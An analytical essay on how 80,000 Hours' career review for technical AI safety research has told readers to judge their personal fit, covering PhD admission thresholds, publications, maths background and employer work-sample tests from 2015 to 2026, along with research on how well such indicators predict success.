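# How 80,000 Hours tells readers to judge their fit for technical AI safety research

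## What the career review is and how its tests of fit changed, 2015 to 2026

80,000 Hours, named for the rough number of hours in a working life, is a nonprofit organisation that gives free careers advice to people who want to do a lot of good through their work. It is part of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to help others most. In an older planning document, 80,000 Hours said it aimed to solve "the most pressing skill bottlenecks in the world's most pressing problems" through online articles and personal advice for talented graduates aged 20 to 40. Its website has a series of career reviews, each about one line of work. One of them, *AI safety technical research*, covers what the job involves, how to get into it, and how readers can guess beforehand whether they would be good at it.

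Technical AI safety researchers look for engineering and mathematical ways to stop AI systems from behaving dangerously. Some work on interpretability, which means studying the inside of a model to find out why it produces the outputs it does. Others test models for dangerous abilities, or design safeguards that keep even an untrusted system from doing much harm. The job does not include work on laws and government policy, which 80,000 Hours covers in a separate review. The organisation thinks technical safety research may be the most valuable career a person can choose, if it suits them.

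80,000 Hours calls that condition personal fit, meaning how well a particular person would do in a particular job compared with others who might do it. It thinks some roles in the field probably matter more than others, but expects personal fit to be the main influence on how much good someone does in any of them. People who have never done the job cannot observe their own fit for it, so they need fit indicators, which are facts about themselves that they can check now and that may predict how they would do later. The only one that appears in every version of the career review is the PhD admission test, which is whether a reader could get into a highly ranked PhD programme. It is a sign of research ability even if the reader never enrols.

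### The roles behind the tests

Readers need two distinctions to understand the current tests. One is between research leads and research contributors. 80,000 Hours built much of the present review on Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022). Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with getting AI systems to aim at what people want. According to the guide, leads add value mainly by choosing good projects and running them, and contributors mainly by carrying projects out quickly, though each needs some of the other's skill. Google DeepMind has separate job titles for the two roles (research scientist and research engineer), while Anthropic gives everyone the title "Member of Technical Staff".

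Rogers-Smith drew the line there because people with PhDs tend to fill the lead roles. 80,000 Hours agrees that the vast majority of leads have a PhD, but adds that contributors sometimes become leads without one, and that the boundary between contributors and leads is getting hard to see at some large labs.

The other distinction is between empirical and theoretical research, which 80,000 Hours treats as ends of a spectrum. Empirical researchers run experiments on existing AI systems, so they spend much of their time programming. Theoretical researchers reason about how future systems could be made safe, often by proving theorems or building mathematical frameworks. Theoretical jobs are scarcer, especially for contributors, and most are probably in universities.

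Together, these distinctions mean that the same person can pass one test and fail another. An excellent software engineer with no publications looks weak as a future lead but strong as an empirical contributor. A mathematician who dislikes coding may differ from that engineer in almost every respect and still have a place in the field. Before 2023, the review had no separate tests for these people.

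### The versions in date order

The earliest version of the review, *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks from superintelligent machines*, dates from December 2015, when people called the field "AI risk research". For it, 80,000 Hours staff talked to academics, managers in AI companies and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early nonprofit in the area. The review covered strategy and forecasting as well as technical work, and was open to economists, philosophers and historians. 80,000 Hours expected everyone to be highly interested in the issues and to enjoy both research in general and thinking about philosophical questions. Only people aiming for technical work also needed a PhD or master's from a top 20 programme in computer science or mathematics, or to think they could realistically do well in one.

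The threshold had barely changed by 2017. In a profile of AI risk written that year for 80,000 Hours and reprinted by American Security Today, Robert Wiblin told readers they might suit technical research if they could complete a doctorate at one of the 20 best programmes in computer science or another quantitative subject. They did not need to have such a background already.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote the next full version. The wiki of the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, dates it to October 2021, while the Forum's copy, Todd's *AI Safety researcher career review* (2021), is dated 23 November. Someone must have edited the English text later, since it now recommends Rogers-Smith's 2022 guide. Todd asked readers whether they had a chance of getting into a top five graduate school in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn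 from data. He also asked whether they were convinced that long-term AI safety matters, whether they had worked as engineers at highly competitive technology companies, and whether they might contribute to a relevant research question.

Benjamin Hilton wrote the 2023 version, which replaced Todd's single list with tests for separate roles. The EA Forum wiki credits him and dates the review 19 June 2023, and the 80,000 Hours archive lists it as first published that month. In a footnote, the author identifies Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, as his brother, which supports the attribution. Benjamin Hilton was a research analyst at 80,000 Hours who had earlier worked for the UK government and done some research in economics and physics.

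| Version | PhD threshold | Other indicators | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Has, or could do well in, a top 20 PhD or master's programme in computer science or mathematics | Strong interest; enjoyment of philosophical questions and of research | Threshold for technical researchers; the rest for all AI risk researchers |
| 2017 profile | Could complete a PhD at a top 20 programme in computer science or a similar subject | None beside the threshold | Technical researchers |
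| 2021, edited later | Has a chance of entering a top five graduate school in machine learning | Conviction that AI safety matters; engineering at competitive companies; a chance of contributing to a research question | One path, with research lead as the eventual aim and engineering as an alternative |
| June 2023 | None | Strong software engineering; tests from Google DeepMind and from a hiring manager at Anthropic | Empirical research contributor |
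| June 2023 | Could have entered a top 10 PhD programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science, after an undergraduate degree planned for it | Four tests from the Alignment Research Center | Theoretical researcher |
| June 2023 | Could enter a machine learning PhD programme in the top 10 (summary) or top 20 (main text) | Publications of the kind that win admission | Research lead |

### What moved, and for what reasons

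The shift in the tests of fit from computer science and mathematics to machine learning is the easiest change to explain, because 80,000 Hours gave its reason. Its June 2017 review by Richard Batty, *Machine Learning PhDs*, advised that a computer science PhD outside machine learning would usually be the worse choice. Batty argued that machine learning would matter more for the future of AI and had wider uses. In March 2018 the organisation devoted a podcast episode, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, to the career this advice implied. Mathematics and theoretical computer science returned as separate thresholds in 2023, but only for theoretical researchers.

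The change in the rank, from 20 to five, is harder to date. It happened between 2017 and 2021, most likely in 2018. That August, Todd published a list of "priority paths", the roles that 80,000 Hours most wanted people to fill, and the organisation announced it on the EA Forum as 80,000 Hours' *These are the world's highest impact career paths according to our research* (2018). Technical AI safety research was among them. A short list would have needed a brief, demanding question about fit, and the 2021 review may have inherited that question. This is an inference, and page dates are weak evidence for when a phrase was added, because 80,000 Hours revises such pages in place. The EA Forum wiki, for example, has cited the priority-paths article under both August 2018 and May 2023.

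Todd set the bar high because he expected people in the top jobs, at places such as DeepMind, OpenAI and the leading university centres, to do most of the research that counted. In his view, readers should therefore ask whether they could get one of those jobs, and admission to a top five school was "a good test" of that, though not a requirement. On this reasoning, the PhD admission test predicts whether a few selective employers would hire someone, and Todd left it to those employers to judge whether that person would do good research. His own examples show that he held the threshold loosely, since none of the three people he profiled on the path had got there by finishing a PhD. Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler had each started one and left for a job in industry, and Chris Olah had no undergraduate degree.

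Hilton gave no reason for relaxing the rank again, and he used two new ranks. In the summary at the top of his version, he says readers are on track to become research leads if they could get into a top 10 machine learning PhD. Under the test for research leads, he describes what it takes to get into a top 20 programme. Both statements can be true, because the second is about admissions and only implicitly about fit. But a reader who could get into the fifteenth-ranked department and no higher can't tell from them whether the test went well.

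The same rank also means different things in different years. In 2017, 80,000 Hours reported that many departments had received record numbers of applications for machine learning PhDs, and it expected entry requirements to rise. If requirements did rise, "top 20" was a harder standard to meet in 2023 than in 2015.

The wording changed along with the numbers. In 2015 the question was whether readers could do well in a top programme, in 2017 whether they could complete one, and from 2021 whether they could get in. The newest of these tests depends on an admissions committee's decision, made before the several years of research that the earlier two were about. For theoretical researchers, Hilton loosened the question further by asking whether they could have got in if they had planned their undergraduate years around it. That version is fairer to people who discovered the field late, but harder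 to check.

The largest change of 2023 was the split by role, which removed the PhD threshold for empirical contributors. Hilton said he split the roles because the routes into them differ, and he took the distinction between leads and contributors from Rogers-Smith. A shift in the job market may also have played a part. In 2015 80,000 Hours described some organisations as "talent constrained", meaning that they found it harder to get researchers than money. Wiblin in 2017 and Todd in 2021 said much the same of the whole field. By 2023 Hilton was warning that jobs were hard to get because the field was short of managers. Although Hilton did not make this argument, a shortage of people who can direct research makes it more useful to tell readers whether they are likely to be leads or contributors.

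Hilton dropped conviction from the list without comment. Todd had wanted even engineers to care about safety, because he thought they would prioritise better, be more motivated and shift the culture around them. Hilton wrote that some engineering roles need little knowledge of safety, though he still advised learning the basics. The tests he borrowed from employers still partly cover conviction. Google DeepMind's test applies only if the applicant's interests match the team's, and the Alignment Research Center looks for people who have already thought a lot about alignment.

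The tests borrowed from employers are the main addition. Up to 2021, the indicators were 80,000 Hours' own judgements, informed by interviews. In 2023, Hilton passed on what three employers had said they look for, and two of the three set a piece of engineering work as the standard. These tests have the advantage of being endorsed by the people who make hiring decisions, but they go out of date as employers' needs change, and 80,000 Hours has to notice when that happens.

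### The review in 2026 and the size of the field

80,000 Hours has continued to update the review but has left its tests of fit almost unchanged. In 2023 it posted a lightly edited copy on the EA Forum as *AI safety technical research career review*. In the website's text of August 2026, ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, appears under its later name, METR, and "labs" have mostly become "companies". The UK's AI Security Institute and the funder Coefficient Giving both appear under names they adopted in 2025, so editing continued after August 2024, the last update that 80,000 Hours listed in its archive up to September 2025. In the tests of fit for each role, the only visible difference is that "gotten" has become "got". The review still describes the Alignment Research Center as one of the few organisations hiring theoretical contributors "as of 2023".

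Meanwhile, the organisation's broader advice has changed. *Your Biggest Lever* (May 2026), an interview with Todd on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, introduced him as the author of a newly rewritten edition of the 80,000 Hours book. Much of the interview was about careers in AI.

Like its tests, the review's figure for the size of the field has become dated. In 2017 Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on how to make AI safe. Hilton's 2023 version estimated that around 300 were doing technical work on existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future. The current text keeps that number but labels it an estimate from 2022. A footnote gives a wide 90% confidence range of 76 to 536 full-time equivalents, a unit that counts two half-time researchers as one.

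A later count suggests that the field has since doubled. Stephen McAleese, in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), estimated that technical AI safety had about 600 full-time equivalents in September 2025, up from his own figure of 300 for 2022, and that non-technical work had another 500. He started from a spreadsheet of known organisations. When a commenter named some that were missing, he replied that he had never come across them and would work on adding them, so the total is more likely to be low than high. The doubling doesn't show that entry has become easier, because McAleese counted people in jobs, not applicants.

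## Whether you could get into a top PhD programme, and what you have already published

The career review treats whether you could get into a good PhD programme as an indicator of fit. People who wonder whether a PhD is for them are often also asking whether they should do one and whether employers will insist on it, but the review doesn't use those answers to judge fit. The three answers can easily differ. Someone might be able to get into Stanford, do better in an engineering job, and never meet an employer who requires a PhD.

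In the summary of the current version, 80,000 Hours tells anyone who "could get into a top 10 machine learning PhD" that this "would put you on track to become a research lead". Further down, it says that getting into a top 20 programme probably takes "something like a first author workshop paper" and "a third author conference paper at a major ML conference". Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and NeurIPS and ICML are two of the biggest. A conference paper has passed competitive peer review for the main event. A workshop is a smaller meeting, usually held alongside the conference, which accepts shorter or unfinished work and is easier to get into. The first author normally did most of the work, and the third author helped. 80,000 Hours is therefore describing someone who has led one modest project and helped with a stronger one.

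For theoretical research, 80,000 Hours asks whether you could have got into a top 10 PhD programme if you had "optimised" your undergraduate degree for it. If so, it says, that is "a decent indication of your fit".

80,000 Hours is more cautious about enrolling. It calls a PhD practically the default for future research leads, because doctoral students practise setting and carrying out their own research agenda. It also warns that many people find the four to six years isolating, and that a lot depends on the supervisor. It says under the tests of fit that many technical safety roles will need a PhD, but in its advice on PhDs it says that some will and many won't.

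The review doesn't explain why admission should be a good sign of fit. Treating it as one seems to assume that committees admit people for their research ability, that this ability lasts and carries over into leading research, and that readers can guess a committee's decision without applying.

### What admissions committees reward

In its 2017 review of machine learning PhDs, 80,000 Hours wrote that admission is "almost entirely dependent on showing that you can do good research". It advised applicants to aim for one or two publications, and thought finishing a paper was worth delaying graduation. It ranked letters of recommendation next, and gave much less weight to grades and scores on the GRE, a standardised test for graduate applicants. The organisation now calls that review outdated, but its newer advice also puts publications and references first. Gleave (2020), who had helped with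 admissions at Berkeley as a doctoral student, wrote in the guide *Careers in Beneficial AI Research* that applicants without a publication are extremely unlikely to get into a top five programme, and that their odds are mostly fixed by the time they write their application.

Readers with the right papers could probably get into a top PhD programme, while those without them probably couldn't. Treating admission prospects and publications as separate evidence of fit therefore largely counts the same thing twice. Most of what an admission decision adds comes from the recommendation letters.

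Admissions committees have little time for each application. Graduate students typically do the first screening, according to Gleave. A colleague of Gleave's at Berkeley reviewed 120 applications of 20 or 30 pages each, spent an average of about eight minutes on each one, and suspected that most reviewers spent less.

In two studies of biomedical graduate students, most standard admissions measures did not predict how many first-author papers students published. Hall, O'Connell and Cook (2017), in *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications*, followed 280 students who entered a doctoral programme at the University of North Carolina between 2008 and 2010. Test scores, undergraduate grades, interview ratings and months of earlier research experience had no detectable relation to the number of first-author papers, but ratings from the people who wrote the recommendation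 letters did. On a scale where 1 is best, students with three or more first-author papers had averaged 1.60, against 1.93 for those who had only been middle authors. *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School* reports that GRE scores moderately predicted first-semester grades, but that neither they nor the other standard measures predicted first-author papers.

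These results are weaker evidence than they look. The North Carolina programme enrolled about 85 of its roughly 1,300 applicants a year, so Hall and colleagues could compare only people the committee had already picked. Research experience might distinguish those 85 from most of the other applicants but not from one another. Hall and colleagues also measured experience in months, and did not test whether earlier publications, which machine learning committees care about most, predict anything.

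*Admission predictors for success in a mathematics graduate program* (Ma, 2018) is the nearest evidence for the theory test. It looked at who finished a mathematics PhD within a time limit. GRE scores predicted finishing, the verbal score better than the quantitative one, but undergraduate grades did not. Ma's explanation is that students from stronger universities had taken more rigorous courses, got slightly lower marks and were slightly more likely to finish. Readers imagining an undergraduate degree optimised for admission should therefore probably imagine prioritising harder courses over better marks. Finishing a doctorate is still very different from doing original theoretical work on AI.

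### Papers depend on mentors

80,000 Hours says applicants need "a fair bit of luck" to get the publications and references, and may have to spend a year or two as research assistants first. Getting these is easiest for students already at top universities, who can approach the researchers around them. *Forecasting Success of Computer Science Professors and Students* (2023) cites an earlier finding that the rank of a student's undergraduate university was the strongest predictor of whether they went on to a leading university. Perhaps the most able students start at the best universities, or perhaps those universities have most of the good projects to offer. The finding is consistent with both explanations.

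Li, Aste and colleagues (2019) came closer to measuring access in *Early coauthorship with top scientists predicts success in academic careers*. They studied 22,601 scientists with careers of at least 20 years in cell biology, chemistry, neuroscience and physics, and checked who had written a paper in their first three years with someone in the top 5% of their field by citations. Among juniors outside the top tenth for each of university prestige, number of papers and citations, 27.2% of those with a top co-author had reached the top 5% themselves by their twentieth year, against 15.7% of those without. Among juniors in the top tenth on all three measures, having a top co-author made no difference. Leading scientists choose whom they work with, so some of the gap may come from talent they had spotted.

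A more recent study gives a reason to discount early papers from a good lab. Zeng, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training*, found that close collaboration with a mentor and a larger group of peers were both associated with publishing more in elite bioscience journals during training, but less after graduation. Someone with two papers from a busy, well-run group should therefore probably give the group some of the credit. Having no papers tells people very little about their own ability if they have never had access to such a group.

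### Whether early success lasts

Laurance, Useche and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Publication Success for Biologists*, tested how well five factors predicted the number of papers that 182 biologists and environmental scientists published in the ten years after the PhD. The best predictor was the number of papers published by the year of the PhD, which on its own explained 8.4% of the deviance, a measure of how much the outcomes varied. Adding gender, native language and the date of the first paper brought this to 16.5%. The prestige of the university added almost nothing, raising the figure for one model from 15.2% to 15.3%. Counting papers up to three years after the PhD gave a much better prediction, explaining 29% of the deviance by itself.

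The "pre-PhD" papers in that study include everything up to the year of the degree, so the students presumably wrote most of them during the doctorate, whereas the career review asks about papers from before it starts. The sample also left out everyone who had quit academia. Bruna (2014), in *On identifying rising stars in ecology*, added that Laurance and colleagues had not allowed for country, type of institution or the share of working time that people had for research, which ranged from 10% to 100% at the University of Florida. Early papers are a real but weak signal here, and papers that people wrote as undergraduates are probably a weaker one.

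*Early-career factors largely determine the future impact of prominent researchers* (Krauss, Danús and Sales-Pardo, 2023) reports that over 95% of prominent researchers across several fields had at least one of four advantages in their first five years, such as a post at a top 25 university or a prominent co-author. But the study started from people who had succeeded. Without knowing how many obscure researchers had the same advantages, we can't tell from this figure how well those advantages predict success.

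Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019), in *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, studied computer science, which is closer to technical AI safety research. They had records for 2,453 faculty at all 205 departments that grant PhDs in the subject in the United States and Canada. They first paired people who worked at similarly prestigious departments but had trained at departments that differed in prestige. Over five years, the partner with the more prestigious doctorate did not publish more papers but received about 301 more citations. Then they paired people with similar training and similar records whose jobs differed in prestige. The partner in the more prestigious department published 5.1 more papers on average and received 344 more citations.

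An earlier paper, *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2016), reported that computer scientists who had trained or worked at top institutions published more from the start of their careers. This seems to contradict the result on papers, but it combines the effects of training and workplace, which Way and colleagues separated. A study of 25 disciplines by Zhang and colleagues, summarised in *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023), suggests that the workplace matters because prestigious institutions had more funded labour, which meant larger groups and more papers.

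Admission to a top PhD may still predict output, because Way and colleagues compared only people who had won faculty jobs. A graduate of an unfashionable department who works alongside Stanford graduates has probably had to be unusually good, which would hide some of Stanford graduates' average advantage. Way and colleagues also point out that a prestigious doctorate helps people get a prestigious first post, which then raises their output. Readers who could get in but don't enrol miss that help, so the later success of top graduates will tend to make these readers' prospects look better than they are.

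All these studies count papers or citations, and none followed AI safety researchers. Besides publishing, a research lead has to choose projects and run a team. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan (2024), in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, think a PhD is excellent for teaching people to predict whether a project will work, but does very little to teach them to judge whether the result would matter for safety. Jan Leike, who was then hiring for OpenAI's Superalignment team, told 80,000 Hours in August 2023 that being a good researcher and being a good manager "can be anticorrelated".

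### Guessing the committee's answer

Readers can easily count their own papers, but their recommendation letters are harder to judge because applicants usually don't see them. The letters matter because, in the North Carolina data, recommenders' ratings were the only part of the application that predicted output. Readers who have a supervisor can ask for an honest opinion, but this doesn't help those without one.

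Folklore about publication requirements makes it harder to guess whether you could get in. The American Astronomical Society (AAS, 2025) noted in a survey of astronomy departments that many applicants believe they need a refereed paper to be admitted. Gleave's advice suggests that this belief is nearly right for the top five machine learning programmes. A student who applies one field's rule to another, or the top five standard to a top 20 department, could easily misjudge their chances.

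The answer also changes with time. Gleave thought it was often worth spending one or two years getting more research experience if no top group made an offer at the first attempt. A reader who couldn't get in today might get in in 2028 with much the same talent, and a second-year undergraduate who has never tried research can infer almost nothing about their fit from a "no".

### An invented example

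Suppose 1,000 people read the review and 50 of them would make good research leads. The PhD admission test passes 30 of those 50, and 38 of the other 950. These numbers are made up, but they show that when few people are suited to a role, most of those who pass a fairly good test can still be unsuited to it.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would make a good lead | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Would not | 38 | 912 | 950 |
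| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Before taking the test, each reader has a 5% chance of being a good lead. Among the 68 who pass, the chance rises to 30 in 68, or about 44%, so most of them would still not make good leads. Among those who fail, it drops to about 2%, but they include 20 of the 50 people who would make good leads.

The chance that a reader who passes the test would make a good lead depends on how common such people are among the readers. If only 10 of the 1,000 would make good leads and the test were just as accurate, it would pass 6 of them and about 40 of the rest, so someone who passed would have roughly a 13% chance of making a good lead.

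The example also shows why the best-known fact about PhDs in the field, that the vast majority of research leads have one according to 80,000 Hours, is of limited use. Like the figure of 30 in 50 above, it describes people who are already leads. Someone deciding what to do needs the figure for people who pass, which can't be worked out from the figure for leads alone. Universities also require their professors to have PhDs, so some of that majority reflects hiring rules.

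Whether it is worse to discourage a suitable person or encourage an unsuitable one depends on who bears the consequences. When Leike urged people who were unsure to apply to OpenAI, Robert Wiblin suggested that discouraging a suitable person was the worse mistake, and Leike agreed. An employer can interview a doubtful applicant and turn them down, but it has no chance to interview someone who read the review, failed its test and never applied.

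### Two people without the degree

Chris Olah left university without an undergraduate degree, did independent machine learning research and eventually got an internship at Google Brain. Olah now leads interpretability research at Anthropic. PhD programmes ordinarily expect a first degree, so Olah would have failed the admission test on paper and belongs with the 20 in the example. Early research output would have been the better guide, because people can do research without being admitted to a university. But Olah is one person, and nobody tracks those who left university and did independent research that led to nothing.

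Daniel Ziegler dropped out of a machine learning PhD at Stanford, spent six weeks preparing for an interview at OpenAI and got the job. His case suggests that you don't need to finish a PhD. If anything, it also supports treating admission as a sign of ability, since Stanford is one of the hardest places to get into.

### Enrolling when AI may arrive first

80,000 Hours says a person's fit with a particular PhD probably matters much more than when transformative AI arrives. It argues that people differ so much in their fit for different roles that a good choice should outweigh a few years' delay. Forecasts are uncertain, which reduces the expected loss from waiting. Students can also do useful research during the PhD, or drop out if transformative AI seems close.

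Leike, by contrast, became less favourable to PhDs. In March 2018, when he worked at DeepMind, he told 80,000 Hours that employers usually required researchers to have a PhD, and he recommended one to people who were in a position to do it. He added that "a PhD is not actually the thing we care about", because the skills that came with it mattered more. By August 2023 he was at OpenAI, where even research scientists did not need one. He told people thinking of starting a PhD to "just go work on the problem now", because he doubted they would have enough time. His team had set itself four years to solve the problem, less than many PhDs take. The change of employer may also explain some of the shift, as Gleave had already listed OpenAI among the labs most flexible about degrees.

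Gleave, who finished a PhD at Berkeley in 2022, made the case for the degree in March 2024. Research leads need to learn which ideas are worth pursuing. Testing an idea alone might take six months, but an experienced mentor can often judge it at once, and a student with a good adviser gets feedback every week. Independent researchers usually lack such a mentor, and research engineers mostly carry out other people's ideas. Gleave did not claim that most people in AI safety should do a PhD, and he noted that becoming a lead takes about five years, so the option looks unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI within that time.

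In the comments, one reader pointed out that "within ten years" could mean next year as well as ten years from now. Another replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible future, and that a PhD could still be worthwhile if it made someone's work three times as good but halved the time they had to do it. One critic thought many PhDs teach bad research habits. Gleave said he had seen plenty of people with flawed advisers turn out fine, but conceded that the admissions process might explain much of this.

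Forecasts have shortened a great deal since then. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, shortened its own in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). Its authors all now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow down substantially. Before the update, even the author with the shortest forecast gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. Someone who started a five-year PhD in autumn 2027 would finish in 2032.

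80,000 Hours' claim that fit matters more than timelines can't hold for every timeline, because a delay matters more when less time is left. The review treats transformative AI by the end of the 2030s as plausible. On that timeline, a student who started in 2023 could graduate in 2028 and still have about a decade to work. If the AI Futures Project is right, almost all the value of a PhD begun now would have to come from research done in its first months, or from the chance that progress slows. A student whose supervisor already works on safety could accept that risk, since the PhD would be a research job from the start. The risk is a poor one for someone planning to build skills by spending several years on an unrelated topic.

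Dropping out is the remaining safeguard. In 2017, 80,000 Hours warned that people who leave a PhD lose most of its value, but it now says that leaving is relatively easy. Ziegler's move to OpenAI supports the newer view, at least for people who can program well enough to get an engineering job.

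## Quantitative background, enjoyment and trying the work

In the summary of its career review, 80,000 Hours tells readers that they need "a strong quantitative background". Under the tests of fit, it says they "generally" need one, though not necessarily in computer science or machine learning. In its advice on learning the basics, it says the maths is usually much less important than programming and practical machine learning.

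The maths 80,000 Hours has in mind is linear algebra, calculus and probability. Neural networks, the models behind most current AI, mostly multiply large tables of numbers, which is linear algebra. Developers train a network by using calculus to work out how a small change to each number would affect the network's errors. Probability helps researchers tell a real result from a lucky one. Most degrees in maths, computer science or engineering cover all three subjects, but 80,000 Hours requires the knowledge more than the degree and lists free courses for people without one.

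Whether someone knows the maths also helps to predict how quickly they will learn the rest. Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote the 2021 recruiting post *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* and estimated in its comments that a good programmer who knew the three subjects could learn enough machine learning in a few months of full-time work that it would no longer be the main obstacle to getting hired. Jones thought the path was longer and harder to predict without the maths, because people differ more in how easily they learn maths than machine learning. Gleave likewise expected software engineers with an aptitude for applied maths to find the move easier. Both were giving their impressions as practitioners, without data. If they are right, finding linear algebra manageable is some evidence about how the next course will go, though never having studied it is not evidence either way.

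For people who have never programmed, 80,000 Hours suggests four other signs: they can break problems down into logical parts, generate and test hypotheses, try out many different solutions, and pay close attention to detail. Debugging draws on these abilities, because a programmer has to work out which part of the code is failing, guess why and try one fix after another. But 80,000 Hours gives no threshold for any of the four, and most people think of themselves as careful and logical, so trying programming is a better guide. 80,000 Hours says a complete beginner can write a small useful program in less than 20 minutes.

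### What early dislike shows

80,000 Hours says readers should probably enjoy programming, but it advises them to practise for some time before giving up because "enjoyment can follow expertise". In *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, Rogers-Smith adds that some people are miserable at first because they think they should already be good.

The two pieces of advice are consistent if disliking programming at first is weak evidence that a reader will never enjoy it, and disliking it later is stronger evidence. To use invented figures, suppose that 60% of the people who will come to enjoy programming dislike their first month, compared with 80% of those who never will. A reader who started with a 50% chance of coming to enjoy it, and disliked the first month, would still have a 43% chance. Now suppose that after a year only 10% of the first group still dislike it, compared with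 80% of the second. A reader with the same starting chance who still disliked it then would have about an 11% chance.

What people dislike also matters. Beginners are often frustrated when their code doesn't run. 80,000 Hours tells them this is normal, and the frustration should ease with practice. Getting a program to work and finding that you don't care is a worse sign. Neither 80,000 Hours nor Rogers-Smith says how long to persist, but Jones's few months would be a reasonable point to reassess.

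Interest in AI risk is easy to mistake for enjoyment of the work. Someone who reads about AI risk every evening may still hate debugging. 80,000 Hours says that for many people the best trial is a job as a machine learning engineer outside safety. Such a job would show whether they like the daily work, but not whether they care about AI risk. In the comments on its 2022 job advert, DeepMind's team explained that it asked applicants why they wanted to work on alignment because it had to filter out uninterested ones before interviews.

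### Where the employers' tests came from

Google DeepMind's test comes from that same May 2022 advert, which says that people who can "reproduce a typical ML paper in a few hundred hours", and whose interests match the team's, would probably get an interview. Reproducing a paper means writing code for the method it describes, running the experiments and checking whether the results match the published ones. Three hundred hours is seven or eight weeks of full-time work.

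The test was only for research engineers, and DeepMind gave it as one of several examples of how applicants overestimate what the company is looking for. The advert also covered software engineers, who needed no machine learning experience, and research scientists, who needed a stronger publication record. Someone who couldn't reproduce a paper might therefore have suited another job in the same advert.

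The difficulty of the test depends on the paper. Rogers-Smith rates training a small language model with existing code as easier than writing a transformer (the design behind modern language models) from scratch. The guide also quotes a staff member at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, who said that anyone who can write a transformer should probably already be talking to Redwood.

The Anthropic test is from Jones's post, dated 23 November 2021. Jones asked whether readers could, in a few weeks, add a feature to a major machine learning library or fix a serious bug in one. A library is a shared collection of code, such as PyTorch, that other programmers build on. In its tests of fit, 80,000 Hours calls the feature "complex" and the bug "very serious", though it uses the milder wording later on the same page. It also leaves out Jones's follow-up question, whether readers could get there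 with another month or two of effort.

Jones liked the test because it was very close to what Anthropic's engineers did all day. Jones paired it with asking people for their thoughts on AI and the future. When a commenter objected that this would favour good talkers, Jones replied that engineers were only supposed to apply the test to themselves. Rogers-Smith added that the test describes people whom Anthropic would hire immediately and expect to contribute in their first week, and that it can't show who could become that capable. 80,000 Hours does not repeat this caveat. A student who reads the test as a measure of fit for the whole field will set the bar much too high.

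The four signs for theoretical research come from the Alignment Research Center's *ARC is hiring!*, which the EA Forum's wiki dates to 14 December 2021. ARC had two researchers then and wanted one or two more. It said people might be an "especially good fit" if they:

- were creative, and perhaps already had ideas about eliciting latent knowledge (the problem of getting an AI system to report truthfully what it knows), "even if they don't work"
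- had experience of designing algorithms, proving theorems or formalising concepts
- knew a broad range of mathematics and computer science
- had thought a lot about alignment.

80,000 Hours calls these "tests of fit" and leaves out the reassurance about ideas that don't work. ARC put more weight on excitement about the work, which is close to enjoyment. It said that "most of all" people should apply if they felt excited about the kind of work in its report on latent knowledge.

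By its 2023 hiring round, announced in *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, ARC had a greater need for people with a strong background in maths, physics or computer science, and was keen on them whether or not they had worked on alignment. Applicants took a three-hour test of maths and computer science puzzles. ARC also offered visits of one to three months to assess fit, and expected to invite about half of the visitors to stay. According to ARC's current hiring page, most of its team joined as visitors first, typically for ten weeks.

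### Cheaper trials

To predict fit with less commitment, 80,000 Hours recommends talking to people and trying the first steps of learning. The table compares these with trials that require more commitment. The commitments listed come from 80,000 Hours and the employers, and the last column is inference.

| Trial | Cost | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a first program | Under 20 minutes | Whether starting is as hard as it looks |
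| Courses in Python, linear algebra, calculus and probability | Varies | How easily the reader learns the basics |
| Talking to a researcher or an 80,000 Hours adviser | Free with 80,000 Hours | How the reader looks to someone who knows the job |
| Reading about a theoretical topic, then looking for new ideas | 20 to 200 hours | Whether the reader likes open-ended thinking |
| Reproducing a paper | A few hundred hours | Whether the reader can build and debug experiments |
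| Visiting ARC | About ten weeks, after selection | How the reader does in the job itself |

Courses have exercises with known answers, so a reader can do well in all of them and still dislike research. For theoretical research, Rogers-Smith suggests spending about 50 hours reading and 50 trying to say something new, and tells people not to conclude much if they come up with little. The aim is to find out whether they enjoy the work and it feels productive.

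Conversations take the least time, but acquaintances tend to soften their feedback. Rogers-Smith suggests telling them how much it would help to hear early that you should switch to something you're better at. Showing them finished work would also help, since they would otherwise judge mainly by how you talk. 80,000 Hours suggests getting feedback on the choice of papers before spending more than about 100 hours reproducing them, which also protects people from wasting unpaid time that many can't spare.

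### How well work samples predict performance

Reproducing a paper and fixing a library are both work-sample tests, which psychologists who study hiring have long rated highly. According to *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (2026), a widely cited analysis placed work-sample tests among the strongest predictors of job performance, along with structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score answers by a fixed standard.

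Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that researchers had overestimated how well selection methods work in general. Hiring studies, like the North Carolina study of doctoral admissions, can usually follow only the successful applicants. Researchers had adjusted their figures upwards to allow for this, often by too much.

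Sackett's team lowered the average estimates for most of the leading methods by between 0.10 and 0.20. These estimates are correlations between test scores and later performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If a correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.35, for example, the test would account for about 12% of the differences in performance instead of 25%. Most methods that had ranked high still did, and structured interviews ranked first. Some psychologists think the revision went too far, at least for tests of general mental ability. Even so, a work sample is useful but far from conclusive evidence of fit, and it isn't clearly better than a good interview.

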